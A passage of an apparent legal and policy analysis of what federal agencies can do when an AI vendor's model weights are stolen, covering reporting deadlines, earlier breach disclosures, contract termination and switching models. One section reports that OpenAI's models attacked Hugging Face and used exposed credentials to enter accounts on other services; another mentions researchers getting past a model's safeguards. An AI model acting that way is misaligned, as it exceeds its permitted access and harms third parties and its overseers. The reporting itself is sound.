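Case A triggers none of the state laws because the research cluster holds no personal information and the theft has not injured anyone. CIRCIA would probably require a report to CISA if the final rule resembles the proposal. For now, the customer agency's best chance of learning of the theft under American law is an 8-K, which depends on whether the developer is a public company and considers the theft material. If the developer has signed the European code of practice, the AI Office should receive a report within five days, perhaps well before any American agency that relies on the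 model.

In Case B, the agency's questions may include personal information. If the vendor reasonably believes the intruder acquired that information, a breach law like California's requires the vendor to immediately notify the agency, which owns the data. Evidence that the intruder could have read the questions may not be enough, because the duty depends on acquisition. A publicly traded cloud company would also have to consider filing an 8-K, and might find the incident material because of the damage to its government business, even if another company owned the weights.

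In Case C, where the stolen model was fine-tuned on an agency's data, the agency has a claim under state breach law only if the data included personal information of a kind the law covers and the model can reproduce it. An agency that trained the model on benefit appeals might have a claim, but one that trained it on building plans would not, however sensitive the plans were. The frontier AI laws give the agency no additional claim because they have no separate rules for models that contain an agency's records.

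The developer in Case D has the most freedom not to disclose. California's breach law requires only a reasonable belief, rather than proof, that someone acquired personal information, but the systems may not have held any. Under the SEC's rule, the intrusion already counts as an incident because it jeopardized the weights, but a company that cannot tell whether they were taken may take longer to decide that the incident is material. The NIS2 regulation is the strictest, since an incident need only be capable of causing the loss of trade secrets to be reportable. Even then, the early warning goes to a European authority, and the American agency may go on using the model without knowing that anyone is investigating.

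## When suspicion starts the clock, and how earlier thefts were disclosed

In Case D, where a developer finds signs of an intruder but no proof that the weights were taken, how long it may wait to give notice depends largely on which event the deadline is counted from. Some rules count from suspicion or discovery, others from a reasonable belief or from a decision about how much the theft matters. These events can be weeks apart, and after some thefts investigators never become certain what happened.

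### Suspicion, discovery, confirmation and materiality

A company suspects a theft once it has a specific reason to think one may have happened, even if an innocent explanation is still more likely. It has confirmed the theft when the evidence leaves no serious alternative, such as when police find the files on a server the intruder rented. California's breach law and the proposed CIRCIA rule use a standard between the two, called reasonable belief, which requires enough evidence to persuade a sensible person but does not require proof.

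A company discovers an incident when it learns of an event that the rule covers, so the time of discovery depends on how the rule defines the event. Under the defense clause a potentially adverse effect is enough, so a contractor discovers the incident when it finds the intruder on a covered system, even if it does not yet know what the intruder took. The clause does not specify who in the company has to know. An automated alert that nobody has read probably does not count as discovery, but it surely counts when an engineer finds the intruder's tools, even if the legal department hears about it a week later. Otherwise a company could postpone its deadline by being slow to tell its lawyers.

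Materiality concerns importance, not certainty. A developer can be sure that someone stole an old model and still decide that investors would not care. It can also decide that the probability that its main product was stolen is material before it has confirmed a theft. Importance also depends on who is judging it. The SEC's test is based on what matters to a reasonable investor, while under the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies that cheat the government, a fact is material if it could influence the government's decision to pay. A theft could therefore be material under the Act but not under the SEC's test.

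### One intrusion under each rule

Suppose the developer in Case D has publicly traded shares and both civilian and military customers. On the night of day 0, a Monday, monitoring software flags an unusual volume of traffic leaving a storage server. On day 3, an engineer finds that someone has used a colleague's password from an unfamiliar address and installed a program for moving files. On day 20, investigators find that the intruder packed the weight files into archives, and that traffic roughly matching the archives' size left the network over the next two nights, though part of the record is missing. They now think copying is probable. On day 45, the FBI finds an identical set of files on a rented server.

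The table shows when the first report would be due, depending on what the storage server held. The GSA rows use the two drafts because the final clause may have a different trigger. The FedRAMP rows assume that a server with government data belongs to a certified cloud service.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Only the developer's own work | Government data as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA clause, March draft | Discovery of a confirmed or suspected incident | Day 6 | Day 6 |
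| GSA clause, June draft | Discovery of an incident | Day 6 or never, depending on the reading | Day 6 |
| Defense clause | Discovery of a cyber incident | Never | Day 6, if the data is covered defense information |
| FedRAMP, older procedure | Security team identifies a suspected incident | Never | Day 3, within an hour |
| FedRAMP, new rules | Provider decides the incident is reportable and rates it | Never | No fixed day |
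| CIRCIA, as proposed | Reasonable belief in a substantial loss | Day 23 | Day 23 |
| SEC rule | Company decides the incident is material | Day 24 to day 51 | Day 24 to day 51 |
| State frontier AI laws | A theft that has led to death or injury | Never | Never |
| EU code of practice | Awareness of the model's involvement in a serious breach | Day 25 or day 50 | Day 25 or day 50 |
| EU NIS2 directive | Awareness of a significant incident | Day 4 | Day 4 |

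A vendor's duty to notify an agency depends more on what the server held than on how strong the evidence is. If the server held only weights, even the FBI's proof on day 45 does not entitle the Department of Defense to a report. If it also held government data, a civilian agency with either GSA draft in its contract would be notified on day 6. The agency would then receive 39 daily updates before the FBI's discovery became reportable, and the vendor should report in the day 20 update that copying was probable.

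An agency's lawyer might argue that the developer discovered the incident on day 0, which would make the 72-hour reports due on day 3. That argument is weak if the alert was for a single burst of unexplained traffic, which could easily be a backup, but stronger if the alert was specific and nobody looked at it for a month.

The SEC's deadline varies most because the company decides when the period begins. If the developer judges the probable theft material on day 20, a Sunday, it must file within four business days, by Thursday, day 24. If it reasonably waits for the FBI's evidence, the deadline becomes day 51. The attorney general could then delay the filing by up to 120 days in total, to day 171. The European code is similarly unclear about whether a developer is "aware" of a theft it considers only probable.

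### Why copying is hard to confirm

Copying model weights leaves the original files in place. Researchers' programs also read the weights every day, so if an intruder used an employee's account, a record of that account opening the files proves little. Investigators therefore look for signs that the files left the network. Large transfers are easier to notice, but an intruder can split the files and send them slowly. At 10 megabits per second, about as much as two high-definition video streams, one terabyte takes a little over nine days to send. If the company deletes its traffic records after a month, an investigation that starts six weeks after the transfer may have no record of it to examine.

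Someone who misses the theft of a password or key can often still notice when the thief uses it. Someone who has stolen weights, however, can run the model on private machines without connecting to the developer's systems again. A developer that missed the copying may therefore never learn of it unless the thief publishes the files or sells access to them.

### RSA's SecurID data, 2011

RSA sold SecurID tokens, small fobs that display a six-digit login code. The code changes every minute or so, and the customer's computer checks it by running the same calculation as the fob (Ladkin, 2021, *The RSA Hack, Ten Years On*). Each fob's codes depend on a secret number called a seed. According to WIRED's *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told*, RSA kept the seeds on one well-protected server, and its token users included people in government and military agencies.

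Intruders broke into RSA in March 2011. RSA's staff traced the attack as it happened, and the company announced it on March 17. It warned that the stolen information could weaken SecurID but did not tell the public exactly what had been taken. Customers most wanted to know whether the thieves could imitate their SecurID tokens. On May 30, Ullrich (2011), in *Lockheed Martin and RSA Tokens*, still had to infer the answer from an intrusion at Lockheed Martin, a large defense contractor.

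Lockheed Martin then confirmed that the RSA data had been "a direct contributing factor" in that intrusion, according to The Register's *Stolen RSA data used to hack defense contractor* (2011). In early June, more than eleven weeks after its first announcement, RSA offered to replace customers' tokens. Lockheed Martin replaced 45,000 tokens, according to Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*. Public accounts describe the contractors' response in more detail than the government agencies' response.

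RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, said a fuller disclosure would have shown the hackers how to carry out more attacks. Darknet (2011) objected that the hackers seemed to know already, so the silence had misled only the customers. That criticism depends partly on the Lockheed Martin connection. Pixel Envy's *Inside the 2011 RSA Breach* reports that former RSA executives now dispute that connection for lack of evidence. Even if the executives are right, customers had to decide whether to keep trusting their tokens without knowing what RSA had lost.

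The theft resembles Case A in that the intruders took RSA's own data from its own server, and customers were exposed because their security relied on identical copies of that data. But a stolen seed helps a thief log in as a particular person, while stolen weights only help a thief prepare an attack. RSA could also restore its customers' security by mailing out new fobs, whereas a developer has no equally simple way to replace a model.

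### Microsoft's signing key, 2023

Microsoft uses secret signing keys to mark login credentials as genuine. In 2023 a hacking group linked to China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, used a stolen key to forge credentials and read other people's email. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel of officials and outside experts, found in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the group entered the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, including the commerce secretary and the American ambassador in Beijing. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

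The email intrusion began by May 15, 2023, and perhaps earlier, since Microsoft's estimate relied on logs that it normally kept for 30 days. The State Department noticed unusual access to its mail systems on June 15. The next day it received several alerts from a rule its security staff had written, and it told Microsoft. The rule used a type of log available only with a more expensive license. On June 23, Microsoft told the Commerce Department that Commerce was also a victim, and on June 26 it worked out that the intruder was using a stolen key. Microsoft published its first account on July 11.

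The Commerce Department depended on Microsoft for this news because it had not bought the license. The department collected the affected employees' devices, suspended use of their mailboxes and began monitoring for related activity, but it could not examine the past activity for itself because the detailed logs did not exist. Microsoft initially reported that the department's data was first accessed on June 21, but records supplied later showed access from June 6.

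Microsoft delayed contacting CISA until it could confirm more details, so CISA approached Microsoft. In September the company published an explanation of how the key had probably been stolen. It soon realized that it had no evidence for a central part of that explanation. It acknowledged this to the Board in November but did not correct the public version until March 12, 2024. Microsoft told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who thought Microsoft had found the cause could not properly judge the remaining risk.

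Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft. Nine months after the discovery, it still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. It suspected a link to a 2021 intrusion into its corporate network, which would mean the theft went unnoticed for about two years. Microsoft was sure that someone had the key only because the group had used it, and a thief who runs stolen weights privately would not leave that evidence.

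In other ways the key was more dangerous than weights. It opened customers' mailboxes directly, although reaching those of government departments required another flaw in Microsoft's systems. But Microsoft could cancel the key within days of learning about the intrusion, which is impossible with a copy of a model.

The Board recommended that cloud companies report any suspected state-backed intrusion into their infrastructure or corporate systems to the government, even where no rule requires it. A developer that ran its own cloud service and followed this advice would report many versions of Case A and Case D. The Board also wanted companies to tell customers early in an investigation what they know and don't know, and to correct mistakes promptly. To help with future investigations, it advised keeping records of all access to a signing key for at least two years after the key expires. Similar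 records for weights would give investigators in Case D a better chance of finding an answer.

### F5's source code, 2025

F5's BIG-IP products manage and secure the traffic entering many organizations' networks. F5 disclosed in its *Form 8-K* (2025) that it had learned on August 9, 2025 of a state-backed intruder with long-term access to its systems. The intruder had taken part of the BIG-IP source code and information about flaws that F5 was still working on. F5 did not say in the filing who had found the intruder or when the access began. People familiar with the matter said the access began in 2023, according to Claims Journal's *Hackers Had Been Lurking in Cyber Firm F5 Systems Since 2023* (2025).

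The Justice Department determined on September 12 that delaying public disclosure was warranted, and F5 filed its disclosure on October 15, 67 days after learning of the intrusion. It had replaced its cryptographic keys and certificates two days before filing, and it released fixes for more than 40 flaws the day it filed, as The Stack reported. Customers could therefore protect themselves as soon as they heard about the intrusion. Until then, they were running products that a foreign government could study in detail, and they did not know they needed to take extra care.

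CISA issued an emergency directive to federal agencies the same day. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, agencies had to list their BIG-IP devices, disconnect unsupported ones, and install updates. The deadline for updates was October 22 for the main products and October 31 for others. F5 had been working with federal law enforcement, so part of the government knew about the theft at least 33 days before CISA told agencies what to do.

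The directive is the closest official precedent for treating weight theft as a danger to customers. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025) quotes CISA's reasoning that the stolen code could give the intruder "a technical advantage to exploit F5 devices and software", since the intruder could search the code for unknown flaws and develop attacks. CISA called this an "imminent threat" to federal networks, although F5 was not aware of anyone exploiting its undisclosed flaws.

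An agency could apply the same reasoning to stolen weights, which also let an attacker study a product in private. This might help the agency in the dispute over FISMA's definition of an incident, which covers events that "imminently" jeopardize information or a system. Even if the definition protects only the agency's own systems, a theft from the developer's research cluster arguably puts those systems in imminent danger. But the danger was more immediate in F5's case than it would be for a model that summarizes appeals, because F5's intruder also took information about unfixed flaws in products that guard whole networks.

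CISA's response also did not need a central list of users, which would not exist for a stolen model. CISA ordered all the agencies under its authority to look for the products themselves, and FedRAMP asked certified cloud providers to check their services and email their agency customers. Something similar could work for a model if agencies know which models are inside the products they buy. However, FedRAMP told agencies to assume that a provider was unaffected if it had not responded, so a provider that ignored the request would have looked safe.

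CISA's *ED 26-01* (2025) relies on a power to act against a "known or reasonably suspected" threat to agencies, so the government can order protective measures before a threat is confirmed. A vendor that waits for proof may be withholding information that CISA could already act on.

### OpenAI's disclosure record

OpenAI has been quicker to disclose incidents when outsiders needed to act. The 2023 intrusion into its internal messaging required no changes from customers, and the public learned of it only through press reports in July 2024. In May 2026 hackers compromised two OpenAI employees' devices and exposed some internal code and the certificates that prove its apps are genuine. OpenAI told users of its Mac apps to update them by June 12, according to Daily Security Review's *OpenAI Confirms Breach via Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*. A theft of weights is more like the 2023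 intrusion, because a developer might see no fix that customers could install.

A different kind of incident in July 2026 shows how much depends on the date of discovery. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, from July 9 to July 13, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, while still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. OpenAI named its models as the source on July 21.

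Tom's Hardware criticized OpenAI for taking ten days from the intrusion to tell Hugging Face, but the delay is shorter when counted from discovery. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI identified the attack on its own test software on July 19. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that they had already been canceled, and realized the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI would therefore have met a 72-hour deadline starting on July 19. The more serious failure was that OpenAI took ten days to notice what its models had begun doing on July 9. Most notification deadlines would not have shortened that delay, because they limit only the time between detecting a problem and reporting it.

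The first disclosure was also incomplete. On July 28, OpenAI (2026) added that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. It promised to continue notifying the services' owners directly. Its willingness to publish preliminary findings is encouraging for government customers, but it was under pressure to disclose because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit. That pressure may be absent after a theft of weights, since there may be no one outside the developer looking.

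### Reasons to wait

False alarms are a good reason not to report every anomaly. Suppose a developer's monitoring software raises 100 alerts a month like the one on day 0, and one a year turns out to be a real intruder. Reporting every alert would send agencies 1,200 notices for each intrusion, and their security staff would soon stop reading them. The State Department had seen false alarms from the rule that caught Storm-0558, and it investigated before calling Microsoft. The risk of a false alarm justifies a few days of checking by the developer, but it does not justify silence after day 3, when an engineer has found an intruder's program on a server that stores weights.

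Early reports can also be wrong and waste effort. Microsoft's first advice led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to suspect that the hackers were stealing login credentials from phones and other devices. The centre spent two days collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could before the theory proved false. Still, it would have been worse off without any warning, and a vendor can reduce the problem by labeling its theories as unconfirmed. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where rapid reporting would interfere with the response, a law could require a simple notice first and a full report later. The Defense Department already accepts incomplete first reports.

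Secrecy is more useful while the intruder is still inside, because an intruder who learns of the investigation may delete logs or hurry to copy whatever is left. Once the weights have left, secrecy may help investigators identify the thief, but it no longer protects the model. F5 had a further reason to wait, because announcing the flaws exposed by the theft before it had fixes would have helped other attackers. These reasons apply mainly to public announcements, since a developer can telephone an agency's security officer without alerting anyone else. Telephoning is also safer than email, because the intruder may be reading the agency's mail, as Storm-0558 was.

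Law enforcement may ask a company not to disclose a theft, and the company should normally take the request seriously. California's breach law allows a delay when notice would impede a criminal investigation. The defense clause has no comparable exception, and the Justice Department's determination in the F5 case concerned the SEC filing, so a contractor should not assume that a delay under one rule suspends its duties under another. If investigators do not want a government customer told, the developer should ask them to put the request in writing and to deal with the agency themselves.

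Vendors also have a commercial reason to wait. F5's shares fell 7.8 percent the day after news that included a warning that customers might delay purchases, according to Hagens Berman, a law firm that represents investors. The firm is investigating whether F5 should have decided sooner that the incident was material.

### Penalties for silence

The False Claims Act carries the largest potential penalty for a vendor that hides a reportable theft from a federal customer. A vendor violates the act if it submits a false claim for payment knowingly or with reckless disregard of the truth. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $28,000 for each false claim, and each invoice can be a separate claim. An employee who knows about the theft can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money, so it is risky for a vendor to rely on its security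 staff's silence.

In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a claim can be false even without an outright lie, if it makes specific representations about what the company provided but omits the company's failure to meet a material requirement. If a defense contractor finds an intruder on a covered system, decides not to report it, and keeps sending monthly invoices that describe its service as secure, the government could argue that it would have withheld payment, or at least demanded changes, if it had known. The Justice Department announced in 2021 that it would use the False Claims Act against contractors that knowingly fail to report cyber incidents as required.

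The violation must be material to payment. In its defense, the contractor could point out that agencies often keep paying vendors after learning of a breach. It could also argue that the government lost nothing, because the model worked as well after the theft as before. The Justice Department's cybersecurity settlements have mostly concerned companies that allegedly misrepresented their security or failed to meet required standards, so they offer little guidance on how a court would value a failure to report a theft of weights.

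The act is much less useful when no rule required the developer to report the theft. In Case A, a developer that says nothing about a theft from its research cluster has probably not made a false claim, unless it has also promised the agency that its weights are secure. But if a federal agency asks, knowingly giving a false answer about a material fact is a crime, so an agency that suspects a theft should ask the developer directly, in writing.

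Active concealment can also lead to prosecution. In 2022 a federal jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a Federal Trade Commission investigation and concealing a felony, after he hid a 2016 theft of users' data. His case involved payments to the hackers and an inquiry that was already under way, so it is not a precedent for punishing a company that merely stays quiet.

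Penalties for misleading investors have been smaller. In 2024 the email security company Mimecast agreed to pay the SEC $990,000 over its disclosures about a state-backed intrusion. The SEC found, among other things, that Mimecast had not disclosed what kind of code the hackers took. A developer that announced the loss of "some technical files" when it knew its weights had been stolen could face a similar complaint. A penalty of that size would cost a company with billions of dollars in revenue much less than losing a few large customers.

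## Suspending a stolen model and switching to another

A federal agency that learns of a theft can usually stop using the model the same day. Ending the contract at the vendor's expense is harder. How quickly the agency can switch to another model depends mostly on what it prepared before the theft.

### Suspending use

An agency can stop sending questions to a model without permission, but a contractual right to suspend use keeps the vendor from treating the pause as a breach, for example where the agency promised a minimum amount of business. Both drafts of the GSA clause let the government suspend use until "performance issues are satisfactorily addressed". That wording suited a model that gave bad answers, but theft doesn't change how a model performs. The final text, which Will quotes, lets the government suspend use "at any time". An agency with that text in its contract could suspend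 use in all four cases, including Case D, where nobody can show that the weights left.

Whether the agency keeps paying during a suspension depends on how it buys the model. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that GSA's October 2026 agreement with Anthropic charges by the token and has no minimum purchase. OpenAI had switched to usage-based pricing in its own government-wide deal a month earlier. Under these terms, an agency stops incurring charges when it stops using the model. An agency that paid for a year of licenses in advance would have to negotiate a credit or end the contract.

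Some contracts will not include the new right for a while. GSA planned to add the clause to its Schedule contracts on November 6, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Thompson Hine's *Government Increases Compliance Obligations for Contractors Providing or Using AI* (2026) explains that contractors have 60 days to accept such an update. If GSA kept to its plan, a vendor could wait until early January 2027 to accept.

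### Ending the contract

Under FAR 52.212-4, the standard federal terms for commercial purchases, an agency can end a contract early by terminating for convenience, which requires no fault by the vendor. A theft of weights is ample reason to do so. The agency then pays the share of the price that matches the work already done, plus reasonable charges that the vendor can show resulted from the termination. If an agency ended a $1.2 million annual subscription after four months, it would owe about $400,000 plus those charges.

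The agency can also terminate for cause if the vendor defaults, breaks a term of the contract or does not give adequate assurances of future performance when asked. The agency then owes nothing for services it has not accepted and can claim damages, which may include the extra cost of a replacement.

A theft alone does not amount to cause, because an intruder can steal weights from a vendor that kept every promise. In Case A, the agency would probably find no broken promise, since the security terms in GSA's drafts protect government data and custom models, and the research cluster held neither. In Case B, the vendor did have to protect the data passing through the region, but GSA's March draft asked only for "reasonable" safeguards. The agency would have to show that the safeguards were unreasonable, not merely that an intruder got past them. Its argument would be strong if the intruder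 used the password of someone who left the company a year ago, and weak if a foreign intelligence service used a previously unknown software flaw.

The agency has a better argument in Case C, because the March draft required the vendor to treat a custom model as the government's confidential information. The vendor could reply that it promised to take care of the model, not to guarantee that nobody would steal it. In Case D, the agency can't yet prove that anything was lost.

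A late report is a simpler ground for termination than poor security. If the contract required notice within 72 hours and the vendor waited a month, the agency can easily show that the vendor missed the deadline. The contracting officer could also ask for written assurances after a theft. A vendor that refused to answer would risk termination for cause, but the vendor in Case A could truthfully reply that it can deliver the same service as before. The request is therefore more useful for getting information than for ending the contract.

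If an agency terminates for cause without good grounds, the standard terms convert the termination into one for convenience. The agency then pays roughly what it would have paid if it had terminated for convenience from the start, plus the cost of the dispute. The details may change. Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations* reports that the government has proposed new rules on contract terminations as part of a wider rewrite of the FAR.

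### Who pays to remove the model

Taking a model out of service costs money even before the agency buys another. Staff have to disconnect it from other software, export the records and check that the vendor has deleted its copies. After a termination for cause, the final version of the GSA clause caps the contractor's liability for these decommissioning costs at 25% of the value of the affected task or delivery order, according to Will. On a $2 million order, the contractor would pay at most $500,000, even if removal cost $800,000.

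Because the limit is a share of the order, an agency could recover very little after a small trial. If a $40,000 order connects a model to a case-management system, separating the two might cost far more than $40,000, but the contractor would owe at most $10,000.

The contractor owes these costs only after a termination for cause, so if the model is stolen but the contractor hasn't breached the contract, the agency pays all of them. The drafts made contractors liable in even fewer cases. In March, GSA proposed that contractors pay only if the agency ended the contract because the model broke the "Unbiased AI Principles", which required truthful and nonpartisan answers. In June, it added more protections for contractors. According to Crowell, a contractor would be liable only if the agency had given specific written notice and the contractor had failed to fix the problem. Pullin and colleagues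 note that the contracting officer would also set the cap in advance as a percentage of the contract's value.

Will reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared from the final clause, and describes the 25% cap without linking it to a particular kind of breach. A theft of weights has nothing to do with political bias, so if the final clause still ties decommissioning costs to bias in different words, even a vendor that hid a theft would owe none of those costs under this provision. A contracting officer should check the wording before counting on the money. The ordinary remedies for breach might still cover some of the cost, though a vendor would surely argue that the capped provision alone governs decommissioning costs.

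*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) states that at the end of a contract the vendor must also permanently delete the government's data and custom developments, including fine-tuned weights and backups, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. After a theft of a custom model, as in Case C, the agency should consider directing the vendor not to delete the weights. Deletion does not affect the thief's copy, and the agency may need an identical copy to find out which of its files the thief could extract.

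### Emergency directives

An agency may also have to stop using a model because CISA orders it to. Section 3553(h) of title 44 of the United States Code lets the secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA's director, issue an emergency directive when a known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or incident poses a substantial threat to an agency's information security. The directive can require the agency to take "any lawful action" concerning the operation of an affected system, including a system that a contractor runs for the agency.

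These directives bind civilian executive branch agencies. They do not cover national security systems or systems run by the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which have their own chains of command. They also do not bind vendors, so CISA could tell agencies to disconnect a model but could not use a directive to make the developer withdraw it.

CISA used this power after the theft of F5's source code, and it could plausibly use it after a theft of weights. Its case would be stronger if agencies had given the model access to their files and email accounts, because an input that misled the model could then do immediate damage. If officials read everything the model produced, CISA might find it hard to call the threat substantial.

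A CISA directive does not change any contract, so an agency that disconnects a model to comply may still owe the vendor a settlement for terminating early. The directive would, however, give the agency a good justification for buying a replacement quickly.

### What switching involves

The agency needs a second model that its security officials have authorized for the same kind of data. The quickest source is often its existing cloud host, because large hosts offer models from several developers and the officials have already reviewed the host's service. Switching to another model in the same government region would be a mistake in Case B, because the intruder was inside that region and the new model would also be exposed until the host removed the intruder.

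The agency also needs a contract that lets it use the second model. A full competition can take months. Federal law allows a faster purchase when the need is unusually urgent, but an agency can't use its own lack of planning to justify one, so a standing agreement is better. Because the Anthropic deal that Wilkinson describes has no minimum purchase, an agency that mainly uses another company's model could keep Anthropic's available and pay almost nothing until it was needed. Such agreements expire, though. As of late October, Google's was due to end on November 15, and nobody had announced the terms of a new one.

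If an integrator built the model into a larger product, the agency depends on the integrator to switch models. GSA's March draft could have slowed the switch, because it required contractors to give 30 days' notice before adding a new AI provider, with no exception for emergencies. The June draft applied the 30 days only to planned changes, according to Pullin and colleagues. An agency could presumably waive a notice period that exists for its own protection.

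After the switch, someone has to rebuild whatever was fitted to the old model. The agency that summarizes appeals may have spent a year refining its instructions so that the model lists every ground of appeal and never omits a deadline. A different model may follow those instructions less reliably, or return the summary in a format that the agency's software can't read. Many systems also find relevant documents using an index of numbers called embeddings. If the new system uses a different model to produce them, the agency has to process all the documents again. Fine-tuning doesn't transfer either, because adjustments made for one set of weights don't work with another. The agency can reuse only its training examples.

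Testing the new model takes longer than connecting it. The agency should run the old and new models on the same past appeals and have officials compare the results. Zava recommends testing the service as users will receive it and comparing acceptable answers, failed tasks, speed and cost. The agency should keep its test cases outside any vendor's tools. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation dashboard to close on November 30, 2026, so a customer that relied on it might have had to rebuild its tests while changing models.

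OMB memorandum M-25-21, which governs how agencies use AI, makes some of this testing compulsory. If a model's output is a principal basis for decisions about people's rights or benefits, the agency must test the model and complete an impact assessment before using it. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if it would unacceptably impede critical operations. A waiver could help the agency switch within days, but it would then be replacing a model that has a known exposure with one whose errors nobody has measured.

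### Portable data and successor models

OMB memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, is the White House budget office's main guidance on buying AI. It directs agencies to guard against vendor lock-in, meaning dependence on a supplier that is too costly to leave, through contract terms on matters such as data and model portability, knowledge transfer and clear pricing. It leaves the details to each contract and does not set a period for testing a replacement.

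GSA's March draft was more specific. It required the vendor to provide tools to export all government data, including conversation histories, uploaded documents and custom knowledge bases, in an open format that another system could read. The export had to preserve the links between records, so that a summary would stay attached to the right appeal. The draft also counted instructions submitted on the government's behalf as government data, so an integrator that wrote the agency's prompts could not have kept them when the agency left. Neither Will nor Zava mentions the export terms in describing the final clause, so an agency should confirm that its own contract has them and try an export before it needs one.

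Portability covers the agency's inputs and the system's outputs, but it does not reproduce the old model's behavior. M-25-22 refers to moving models as well as data, but a developer is unlikely to hand over the weights of its main product, and after a theft the agency wouldn't want to move those weights elsewhere.

The final clause, as Zava describes it, also covers successor models. Before discontinuing or replacing a model, a contractor must use reasonable efforts to give the government access to both the old and new models at the same time, for at least 30 days for a major version or 15 for a minor one. The government may run its own automated tests on the system, and the contractor must use best efforts to provide the tools. If a third party controls the retirement, the contractor need only notify the government within five business days of learning of it and use best efforts to provide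 the successor as soon as it is available.

GSA wrote these terms to stop vendors from withdrawing a model too quickly, but after a theft the agency may be the one that wants a quick change. The terms would help if the developer decided to retire the stolen model early, since the agency could ask for both versions to run side by side. But they require only "reasonable efforts", so a vendor could say that security required a faster change. The terms also don't require the vendor to produce a successor if the agency loses confidence in the current model.

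The notice developers give before ordinary model retirements is a rough guide to what they consider an orderly schedule. Zava notes that Anthropic gave 61 days' notice before retiring one version of its Sonnet model on November 30. After a theft, a careful agency with no fallback might need about as long to switch, and would have to decide what to do with the stolen model in the meantime.

### The order to stop using Anthropic's technology

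On February 27, 2026, President Trump announced on social media that federal agencies must "immediately cease all use" of Anthropic's technology, but he allowed the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. Anthropic had refused to drop its restrictions on using its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The defense secretary designated the company a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing business with it, according to Thompson Hine.

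Within days, the State Department switched its in-house chatbot to an OpenAI model, and the health department directed employees to ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government from enforcing the president's order and the Pentagon's measures. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a separate procurement law, while it considered the company's challenge.

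By late October the ban no longer kept civilian agencies from buying Claude. GSA had just signed its expanded government-wide agreement, and Wilkinson described the company's relations outside the Pentagon as apparently solid. The company's legal dispute with the Pentagon continued.

The State Department's experience suggests that an agency can quickly change the model behind a general-purpose chatbot if it controls the interface and already has another supplier. It doesn't show that the new model worked as well, because checking thousands of answers takes much longer than changing a setting. A model is also easier to replace when it helps staff draft emails than when its output feeds into other software.

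The six-month period is weaker evidence than it seems, because it was a limit the president announced rather than a measurement of how long the work took, and the court intervened after about four weeks. Still, the president wanted the company out of government at once but made an exception for the agencies that presumably relied on it most, which suggests that switching quickly would have been hard for them.

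Under the order, as after a theft, the old model kept working and agencies could in principle run two models side by side. But the order required agencies to leave the company altogether. After a theft, an agency could stay with the same developer if the developer had a sufficiently different model that the intruder had not reached. The agency would also be acting on a security concern instead of a dispute over contract terms, so a vendor might find it harder to persuade a court to intervene.

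### The June 2026 shutdown

In June, customers lost two of Anthropic's models with no phase-out. On June 12 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau told the company that it needed a license to share Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 with any foreign national, including those it employed. According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It could not verify every user's nationality in that time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

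The government imposed the controls after Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Almost 20 days later, the commerce secretary withdrew the controls in return for commitments from Anthropic, but reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Customers got no notice of the controls and had no say in how they ended.

An agency that relied on one of these models to summarize 200 appeals each working day would have built up a backlog of more than 2,000 unless it had another model or enough staff to take over. The letter did not cover the company's other models, so some customers could presumably switch to those. Spencer Fane now advises companies to have a documented migration plan, a tested backup and a target time for restoring service. It also recommends a contractual right to use a competitor's model during a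 disruption, even if the main contract is exclusive.

The episode shows how fast a developer can withdraw a model, but it provides little evidence of how fast customers can replace one, since some may have waited for it to come back. The loss was also more abrupt than a theft would normally cause, because an agency can keep using a stolen model while it tests a replacement. Still, an agency whose backup could have met its needs for those 20 days would also be well prepared to switch models after a theft.

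Commerce could conceivably use the same power after a theft, for example if it feared that the intruder would return. But switching off the developer's service would not disable the stolen copy, so the agency might be left without a working model while the thief still had one.

### Replacements that share the stolen weights

Switching models protects an agency only if the replacement does not run on the stolen weights. Several companies may sell the same model under different product names, and a second cloud host may run an identical copy. An agency that replaced its chatbot with an assistant built on the same model would be just as exposed as before.

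An attack prepared on the stolen copy may also work on a newer version from the same developer, because developers often make minor updates by training the existing weights a little further. The GSA clause allows only 15 days of testing for minor versions, so they are likely to be the quickest replacements but also the least protective. The agency should ask the developer whether it trained the new model from the stolen weights.

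The agency should also ask where the developer stored the new model. In Case A, the research cluster may have held both the current model and the next version, and an intruder with two weeks of access might have taken both. In Case D, an agency that switches to another model from the same systems could be switching to one that was also stolen.

A model that another company trained independently is usually the safer choice. But text designed to mislead one model sometimes misleads an unrelated one, so the agency should include any known attacks in its tests. In Case C, switching suppliers does not stop the thief from recovering agency files from the old weights.

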